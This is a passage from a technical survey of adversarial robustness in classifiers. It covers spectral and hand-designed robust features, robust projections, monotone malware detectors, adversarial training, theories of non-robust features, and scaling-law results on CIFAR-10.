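The numerator is the most the second eigenvalue can vary as edges are added or removed. The denominator is the gap between the second eigenvalue and the third. If that gap is small, another eigenvector is almost as good a solution, and a slight change to the graph can make it the best one. Two unit vectors are at most √2 apart if we can flip the sign of either, so the bound is informative only if the fraction is below 1/4.

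Suppose the data form two clusters of equal size, with distances of at most 4ε inside a cluster and at least 10ε between clusters, and let $T = 6\varepsilon$. The graph joins every pair inside each cluster even at the lower threshold of 4ε, and it joins no pair from different clusters even at the upper threshold of 8ε. A Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each connected component of its graph, so $\lambda_2^-$ and $\lambda_2^+$ are both zero while $\lambda_3^-$ is positive, which makes the bound zero. With $n$ points in total, the feature is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on one cluster and $-1/\sqrt{n}$ on the other, and no perturbation up to ε changes it.

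With ten such clusters, $\lambda_3^-$ would be zero too, and the bound would break down. A second theorem covers several eigenvectors at once, and nine eigenvectors would separate ten clusters.

A similar theorem applies to a single new input, but it is harder to use. A typical entry in a unit-length eigenvector is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 training points, so a guarantee that the feature moves by less than 0.1 would be useless.

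### If the spectral feature fails

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose some function, built by any method, has the required spread, and its values over the dataset move by at most δ in total (in ℓ2) when every point moves by up to ε. Then the spectral feature for threshold 2ε/3 moves by at most δ′ when every point moves by up to ε/6, where

$$\delta' = \delta\,\sqrt{\frac{8(d_\varepsilon + 1)}{\lambda_3 - \lambda_2}}.$$

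Here $d_\varepsilon$ is the largest number of neighbours any point has at threshold ε, and the eigenvalues are those of the graph with threshold ε/3. In the proof, an allowed perturbation can swap two points within ε of each other, so a robust function must give them similar values. The second eigenvalue must therefore be small. So if a spectral feature changes a lot under perturbation, that is evidence that no feature of this dataset can be very robust.

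In practice the converse rarely applies. If the graph at threshold ε/3 has three or more connected components, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are both zero and the bound is infinite. Images in ordinary datasets are much further apart than the usual radii, so nearly every image would be its own component. Garg and colleagues say that a useful bound would often need an extremely large dataset, and that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

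### The concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) devised a synthetic problem that looks easy but that ordinary training does not solve robustly. Every input lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the label identifies the sphere. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors on the inner sphere, where the correct label never changes. The mean ℓ2 distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

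The figure of 0.18 covers only errors on the sphere. An adversary who may leave the sphere can reach even the ideal classifier's decision boundary, halfway between the spheres, with a change of just 0.15.

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that holds for every classifier on this problem. If the classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most about

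$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. In high dimension nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to the equator, so a cap with even a small share of the area reaches almost that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 in 100 limits the mean distance to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million raises the limit only to 0.21.

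Three quite different networks came close to this limit, so Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the only way to become more robust on this problem is to make far fewer errors. This was difficult even with a well-suited model. They tried a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. Such a network classifies perfectly if every semi-axis of the ellipsoid is between 1 and 1.3 long. It found a perfect solution with unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but well over half of its 500 semi-axes were outside that range.

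Spectral features solve the problem because distances between random points on a high-dimensional sphere hardly vary.

| Pair of random points | Typical distance | Joined at T ≈ 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the inner sphere | 1.41 | Yes |
| One on each sphere | 1.64 | No |
| Both on the outer sphere | 1.84 | No |

At this threshold, the inner points form one fully joined group and every outer point is isolated. A new input joins either all of the inner training points or none of them, and moving it by up to 0.0375 does not change which. Garg and colleagues prove that the features map almost the whole inner sphere to one point and almost the whole outer sphere to another, so a linear head can separate them. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails here because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points.

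This is consistent with the limit that Gilmer and colleagues proved, because the share of inputs on which the spectral features fail shrinks exponentially with dimension, and at error rates that low the limit no longer forces the distance towards zero. However, the guarantee needs a very high dimension. In 500 dimensions, about 11% of pairs on the inner sphere are further apart than the proof allows, so the guarantee does not cover the case that Gilmer and colleagues tested. Although the spheres were hard for the training methods, they have a much simpler robust feature, the length of the input. It changes by no more than the size of the perturbation and gives the full distance of 0.15.

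The spheres may not reveal much about real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits, with a mean distance of 6.59 from a digit to the nearest error. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance was only 1.3, so the network could become far more robust without making fewer errors.

In later theory, whether adversarial examples can be avoided depends on how spread out each class is. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) recounts that they are inevitable even for perfect classifiers under some assumptions about inputs that fill a high-dimensional cube, but not inevitable if each class is sufficiently localized. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a sphere in 100 dimensions. If one class occupies a small region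 and the other covers the whole sphere, a perturbation of 0.1 can change the label of every point in the small class. A flat boundary between the classes is quite robust if both occupy small regions.

### Spectral features on handwritten digits

Garg and colleagues tested their features on 11,000 MNIST images, 10,000 of them for training. They joined images within an ℓ2 distance of 9 and used a version of the Laplacian rescaled for uneven numbers of neighbours. Each image's 20 features came from the second to twenty-first eigenvectors, and a linear head predicted the digit from these. A second version, which joined every pair of images with a weight that falls as the distance grows, did better than the first, which uses only whether each distance is within the threshold.

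Garg and colleagues compared the weighted spectral features with a small neural network trained adversarially. At large enough perturbations, the spectral features gave higher accuracy than the network. But they generated the perturbed images by attacking the network, then reused them to test the spectral features. Such transferred attacks are weak evidence of robustness because they don't exploit the weaknesses of the model being tested. A direct attack would need gradients through the eigenvector calculation, which they considered too computationally demanding. They warned that stronger attacks might lower the accuracy of the spectral features and presented the experiment as a proof of concept.

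In a second experiment, Garg and colleagues tested whether the eigenvalues of a dataset predict how robust a classifier trained on it will be. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they calculated their bound, trained a small network adversarially, and measured its error rate under ℓ2 perturbations of size 1. The correlation between the bound and the error rate, which they report only with one outlier removed, was 0.52. The eigenvalues therefore predict robustness only in part, accounting for about 27% of the variation in error rate.

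### Choosing features by hand

A person who knows the task can sometimes name a robust feature directly. For example, a stop sign should remain red and octagonal after small changes to its pixels. Eykholt and Prakash (2018), in *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering*, proved two theorems about such features. In the serial theorem, if no perturbation up to a given radius changes a feature, then none changes the output of a classifier that uses only that feature. The parallel theorem extends this to several features at once. Both follow immediately because a function returns the same output for the same input. The classifier needs no margin, but the feature must stay exactly the same, so the theorems suit categorical features such as colour better than continuous ones.

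When features have different radii, the guarantee for their combination holds only up to the smallest radius, and only for inputs at which every feature is robust. If two features are each robust on 75% of inputs, the guarantee may cover as few as 50% of inputs.

Colour and shape together identify a stop sign, but they can't distinguish "left turn ahead" from "right turn ahead" because both signs are yellow diamonds. Eykholt and Prakash therefore propose running an ordinary classifier alongside the features and discarding any label that the colour and shape rule out. An adversary could no longer get a stop sign labelled as a left-turn sign, but could still get a left-turn sign labelled as a right-turn sign.

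Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, built a colour detector of this kind. It finds the sign in the image, assigns each pixel to red, yellow or blue, and takes a weighted vote. They attacked an ordinary sign classifier with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 to make it misclassify stop signs as blue or yellow signs. The detector still classified the sign as red in 93.5% of the successful attacks aimed at blue signs and 95.3% of those aimed at yellow signs.

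These attacks did not target the colour detector. When Eykholt and colleagues shifted whole colour channels up or down by 8/255, the detector's answer stayed the same for only about 75% of the stop signs. Most failures were on poor images, such as very dark ones, in which red is already close to blue. The 75% figure may be too high, since uniform shifts are a small part of what an adversary could try.

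Their other, simpler feature rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white before classification. They then attacked the resulting models with ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Model | Unperturbed | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary with rounding | 98.9% | 74.64% | 64.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.0% | 89.7% | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained with rounding | 99.3% | 91.1% | 87.1% |

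Rounding works on MNIST because about 90% of the pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 cannot push these past the cut-off of 0.5. Based on Eykholt and colleagues' description of the remaining pixels, an adversary could flip roughly 60 of the 784 pixels in a typical image. Rounding also made training much faster. The model with rounding reached 80% accuracy under attack after 2.9 minutes without adversarial training, while the adversarially trained model without rounding took 96 minutes.

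The 74.64% is probably an overestimate. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based attack needs a workaround. Eykholt and colleagues describe using one only for the adversarially trained version. The method also depends on the data. In a colour photograph, many pixels have intermediate values, so an adversary could flip far more of them, and rounding would destroy much of the detail that distinguishes the classes.

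### Robust projections

A projection keeps some directions in the input space and discards the rest, so any part of a perturbation that lies in the discarded directions has no effect. Principal component analysis, the standard method, picks the directions that lose the least of the data. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, add a condition that limits how far a perturbation can move the result. For a projection Π and ℓ∞ perturbations up to ε, the largest possible displacement is exactly

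$$\varepsilon\,\|\Pi\|_{\infty \to 2}, \qquad \|\Pi\|_{\infty \to 2} = \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le 1} \|\Pi r\|_2.$$

This norm is small when the projection keeps only directions that depend on few input values. With four input values, a feature that depends only on the first moves by at most ε, while a feature in the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) can move by 2ε because an adversary can change each of the four values by ε. For $n$ input values, the norm is between 1 and √n.

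Awasthi and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 images after a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image by the strength of patterns of different frequencies. Projecting the 1,024 values of one colour channel to 200 dimensions kept over 99% of the signal. The projection had a norm of about 20, compared with a maximum of 32. With the head from the earlier example, which tolerates a displacement below 0.4, a norm of 20 gives a certified radius of 0.4/20, or 0.02. Without the projection, the radius would be 0.4/32, or 0.0125.

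Finding the best such projection is computationally intractable in general. Awasthi and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within constant factors of the best error and the best norm, but it is too slow to use in practice. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020), replaced it with a faster heuristic and combined the projection with randomized smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. For all three colour channels of CIFAR-10 together, the norm was 30.2 instead of 55.4, so the same ℓ2 guarantee gives an ℓ∞ radius about 1.8 times as large.

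The projection also improved the ℓ2 results. Among models that were correct with a certified ℓ2 radius of 1 on at least 35% of images, accuracy on unperturbed images rose from about 50% to about 65%. At very small radii, the earlier method without a projection was better, because the projection discards a little useful detail. The ℓ∞ guarantee covers limited changes to the strengths of the frequency patterns, and it does not translate directly into a guarantee under the usual limit on each pixel.

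### Accurate features that ignore most of the input

High accuracy does not show that a set of features has kept everything that matters. Gilmer and colleagues considered a classifier for the spheres that measures the length of the input using only some of its coordinates. In 2,000 dimensions, the classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of about 1 in 10¹⁴, which is too low for random testing to detect.

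This partial length is a stable feature, since it never changes by more than the size of the perturbation. But discarding coordinates brings the classes closer together. A typical point has a partial length of about 0.62 on the inner sphere and 0.80 on the outer one, so the distance to a boundary halfway between them falls from 0.15 to about 0.09.

An adversary can also change only the coordinates that the classifier ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues designed attacks of this type on a similar classifier. Scaling up the ignored coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, which changes the correct label but not the classifier's. Rounding pixels has the same weakness, as they show with a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

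### Features that an attacker can only increase

Malware detection needs a different kind of robustness because the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so the attacker can add any amount of harmless material as long as the program still works. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes two possible defences. The first is to use only features that the attacker cannot change, but few such features exist because padding a program alters almost everything a detector measures.

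A partial version of the first defence has had some success. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) studied PDF malware and its conserved features, which real attacks tend to leave unchanged. For detectors based on file structure, adversarial training on feature values gave too little protection against real modified files, but it became effective once the training kept the conserved features fixed. The retrained detectors also withstood some attacks that changed those features.

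The second defence uses features that the attacker can only increase, together with a monotone classifier, meaning one whose "malicious" score never falls when a feature rises. Every modified version of a program therefore scores at least as high as the original, so a program above the threshold stays above it. This guarantee covers additions of any size, but additions can still make a harmless program look malicious.

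Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs for this purpose, including the number of sections and the number of imported functions. Counts are suitable, unlike proportions, because adding other bytes lowers the share of any one byte. They also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one applied to suitably processed features. They build those features from the robust detector's scores, so the proof doesn't help find such a detector.

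Monotone detectors have usually been less accurate, because signs that a program is harmless can't lower its score. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, made a network monotone by requiring non-negative weights, then relaxed the restriction to recover accuracy. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) kept the restriction, so attackers can lower a program's score only by removing malicious features. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) report in *More Is Never Less* that an earlier monotone detector lost about 13% of its detection rate.

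Herzog and colleagues reduced this drawback for Android apps by changing how the detector combines its evidence. An ordinary detector sums the contributions of an app's features, so an attacker can cancel malicious evidence by adding harmless features. If one suspicious feature contributes 3 and the attacker adds three harmless ones at −1.5 each, the total falls to −1.5. Their detector, MalSets, turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. In the example, the largest value stays at 3 however many harmless features the attacker adds. Only the final stage, which turns these maxima into a score, has to be monotone, so the earlier stages can learn more complex patterns.

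None of the five families of attack that Herzog and colleagues tried evaded MalSets, and it had the highest F1 score, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, of all the detectors they tested under attack. The design guaranteed that no attack would evade it, since every attack could only add features. The more informative result is that its accuracy without attacks matched that of the best existing detectors. The guarantee does not cover attacks that remove or disguise features, which are feasible on Android and which Herzog and colleagues did not test.

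## Learning robust features by adversarial training

The features in the previous section came from the geometry of the data or from a person's knowledge of the task, and they worked best on simple datasets. For ordinary photographs, the usual approach is adversarial training, in which a neural network learns its own features from inputs that an attack has perturbed.

### One training step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L$, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

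$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

This is a min–max problem. The inner maximization looks for the most damaging perturbation of each input, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights. The standard inner search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it climbs the loss. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, for which one training step goes as follows:

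1. Start from a random perturbation within the radius.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set by trimming any change larger than 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken ten steps.
5. Calculate the loss on the perturbed images and update the weights to lower it.

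Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of such a step at nine times that of an ordinary one.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner search is exact. In the earlier example, an ℓ∞ radius of 1 lowers the score from 20 to 13, because the dual norm of the weights is 7. The loss of a deep network has many local peaks, and PGD may stop at a low one, so training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. If PGD finds a perturbation with a loss of 0.4 but misses one with a loss of 3, the weight update targets the first loss and may not reduce the second. Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee robustness, and the only way to judge the finished network is to attack it or apply a separate proof method.

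### Why adversarial training selects robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain the effect of adversarial training in terms of the features a classifier relies on. They consider two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale every feature $f$ to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some $\rho > 0$

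$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an adversary perturbs every input in the worst way, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Unlike Garg and colleagues' conditions for a robust feature, these definitions involve the labels.

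Suppose an input has two independent features. The first has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally useful, since after scaling each has a correlation of 0.71 with the label $y$. If an adversary can shift either feature by 0.2, the first feature's correlation can fall to 0.57, while the second's can fall to −0.71, so that it predicts the wrong class.

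Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the first feature. The most accurate linear classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The second value needs the larger weight because it varies on a smaller scale, and that weight makes the score very sensitive to small changes. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model of this kind, fitted by maximum likelihood, and proved for a slightly relaxed version of the problem that ℓ2 adversarial training keeps the means but replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with

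$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where λ gets smaller as the training radius grows. With λ = 10, the variances in the example rise from 1 and 0.01 to 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The accuracy of a linear classifier with weights $w$ under ℓ2 perturbations up to ε is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right),$$

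where Φ is the normal distribution function, μ holds the means for the class $y = +1$ and Σ holds the true variances.

| Weights | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10), ordinary training | 92% | 50% |
| (0.84, 0.73), adversarial training | 86% | 79% |
| (1, 0), first value only | 84% | 79% |

The adversarially trained classifier is somewhat less accurate on unperturbed inputs because it relies less on a feature that predicts the label.

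### Two experiments with altered datasets

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features. In their first experiment, they tried to remove such features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until an adversarially trained encoder gave it nearly the same features as the original. They kept the original's label. The features that the robust network uses should then be the only ones that predict the label, because anything left over from the random image is unrelated to it. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way with an ordinary encoder. They trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training and tested them on the normal test set.

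| Training | Unperturbed | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust encoder | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary encoder | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data was enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust network. But the new network lost most of the first network's robustness at radius 0.5, so training on the altered images did not transfer everything that made the first network robust.

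In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough for accurate classification. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then changed its label to that class. They chose the wrong class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next class on the list. To a person, every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. Under a fixed rule, the visible content of the images is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned to rely on that content would do badly on normal images.

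| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the labels of normal images. This may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both may have learned the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial perturbations from which a new network cannot learn to classify normal images.

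### Shortcuts, fragments and interference

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that networks can learn from these perturbations, but argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under other training methods too. They rebuilt the datasets from the first experiment and used them to train encoders in four ways: supervised learning, contrastive learning (matching different views of the same image), filling in masked patches, and removing noise with a diffusion model. They then trained a linear head on each encoder and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Attacks also transferred well between architectures but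 poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

They also found that networks trained on the robust images were not very robust. In one supervised test, accuracy was 12.37% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. That radius allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.87, so this result is not directly comparable with the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The poor performance under other training methods also does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues' definition of usefulness, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label.

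Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose. They trained networks on the "mislabelled" images, where only non-robust features are useful, and tested them on images rebuilt from robust encoders, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy would be at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy there was 21–23% when the wrong labels were random and 11–14% when they followed a fixed rule. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, the fixed-rule networks reached 22–24%. The two kinds of feature therefore overlap. However, the random-label networks reached 46.8% on normal CIFAR-10 images, so the overlap may account for only part of what they learned.

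A third account attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.3, activating one feature at strength 1 adds 0.3 to the reading of the other. Natural inputs activate few features at a time, which keeps the total interference small, but an adversary can activate many that all push towards the same wrong class.

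Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task in which the correct label is always known, even after a perturbation. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the class with the most evidence is correct. When they forced a network to compress the classes into fewer dimensions than there were classes, PGD attacks closely matched the perturbations predicted from the overlaps between features (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

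The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a vision transformer and compared an attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Interference between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on the ten-dimensional version, although interference in earlier layers might still matter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in non-robust networks as in robust ones. This fits the account, but adversarial training could reduce interference as a side effect.

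Several explanations may be partly right, since, as Stevinson and colleagues note, an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Experiments that change only the network or only the data could separate them:

- **Removing the overlap between features while keeping the same photographs.** If interference is the main cause, the distance to the decision boundary should grow. If non-robust features are, the distance should stay small because the same brittle patterns still predict the labels. The artificial task cannot settle this because its data contained no such patterns.
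- **Repeating the "mislabelled" experiment with perturbations designed only to exploit interference.** If a new network trained on them classified normal images well, the perturbations would contain real information about the classes. Successful transfer of an attack is not enough, because networks trained on similar data also develop similar interference.
- **Removing large meaningful patterns, such as dogs' heads, from the images.** Non-robust features that are fragments of these patterns would stop predicting the label, while unrelated artefacts of the dataset would continue to do so.
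- **Measuring the overlaps in networks trained by different methods.** If attacks transfer whenever two networks have similar overlaps, whatever the training method, then interference could also explain the results of Li and colleagues.

### Enlarging the distance itself

Standard adversarial training lowers the loss within a fixed radius of each input, which does not always move the decision boundary farther away. Suppose the boundary is 2/255 from an image and the training radius is 8/255. PGD will probably end at a point well beyond the boundary, and lowering the loss there can leave the boundary where it is or even bring it closer. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma et al., 2018) proves that a successful update increases the distance from the input to the boundary if the training radius equals the current distance. With a smaller radius, the update increases a lower bound on the distance, but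 with a larger radius, it increases only an upper bound.

Their alternative, max-margin adversarial training, uses a separate radius for each image. "Margin" means the distance in input space from an image to the decision boundary. For each correctly classified image, the algorithm runs PGD and then searches the line between the image and its perturbed version for the point where the label changes. If that point is closer to the image than a chosen maximum, the network trains on it. The network trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way.

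Training at the boundary works because the loss there controls how the boundary moves. Let $M$ be the margin in the scores and $\delta^*$ the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary. If the scores are smooth, a small weight update $\Delta\theta$ changes the distance $d$ by approximately

$$\Delta d \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta M(x+\delta^*) \cdot \Delta\theta}{\|\nabla_x M(x+\delta^*)\|_2}.$$

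The numerator is how much the update raises the margin at the boundary point, and the denominator is how steeply the margin changes with the input there. The same update can move the boundary away from one image and towards another.

In practice, the algorithm only approximates $\delta^*$. When Ding and colleagues trained on the boundary points alone, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD was less effective at finding the boundary. Adding the loss on unperturbed images corrected this. They compared the final method with fixed-radius training on CIFAR-10, using repeated PGD attacks and attacks transferred from other models.

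| Training (ℓ∞) | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| PGD, radius 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| PGD, radius 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| PGD, radius raised gradually to 24/255 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| Max-margin, maximum 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

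Fixed-radius training collapsed at 24/255 but recovered when the radius grew gradually, as the theory suggests. Max-margin training was much less sensitive to its setting and kept most of its accuracy on unperturbed images even with a maximum of 32/255. It also left fewer images very close to the decision boundary. In an ℓ2 experiment, 20.4% of the measured training images were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 37.8% under fixed-radius training.

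TRADES, the best fixed-radius method, trains on unperturbed images and adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the network's predictions. It was more robust than max-margin training at radii up to 12/255 and only slightly less robust at larger ones. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, so stronger attacks could change the comparison.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate the distance from images to the decision boundary after each pass through the training data. In ordinary training, the average distance rose after the first pass and then declined, even while test accuracy was still improving. The decline was similar for training and test images, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance,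 so part of the measured change could come from changes in how well the attack works.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also go on for too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows a typical case on CIFAR-10, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then falls significantly, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that this robust overfitting is more severe at larger perturbation radii and less pronounced at 2/255.

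The usual remedies for overfitting in adversarial training are to stop early and to average the weights over recent training steps. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), these help only partly, and the suspected causes of the overfitting include memorization of non-robust training examples. Researchers who stop early need separate validation images to decide when to stop, because using the test set to pick the best point would inflate the result.

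A shortage of data makes the problem worse. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models. In one theoretical model that Ilyas and colleagues describe, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the input dimension. Their account suggests that robust learning needs more examples because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image.

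Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images generated by a diffusion model to measure how much the extra data helps. With real images only, the model reached 77.2% accuracy on unperturbed images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255. With 90% generated images, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. They trained their final models without early stopping and used the last checkpoint.

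### How far scaling has gone

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness depends on the size of the network and the amount and quality of generated data. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the adversarial loss with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. With high-quality images, the best use of extra computation was to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

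A network trained according to this rule on 300 million generated images, using over 10²¹ operations, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The previous best was 71.07%. The formula also showed that earlier networks were larger than they needed to be. A network with 79 million parameters beat an older one with 267 million using the same training compute.

The fitted curves level off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching this plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips in use at the time. They extrapolated to hundreds of millions of times more computation than they used and assumed that the training method stays the same. A better method could change both the computation required and the plateau. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a larger vision transformer and much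 longer training, only 1.3 points above the 2024 result.

To investigate the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the projected plateau.

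The agreement is suggestive, but three labellers from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the study does not measure how well people would resist attacks designed to fool people. Even so, the study shows that a change of 8/255 is not always harmless on CIFAR-10, although Addepalli and colleagues described changes of that size as imperceptible. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so most of the gap remains.

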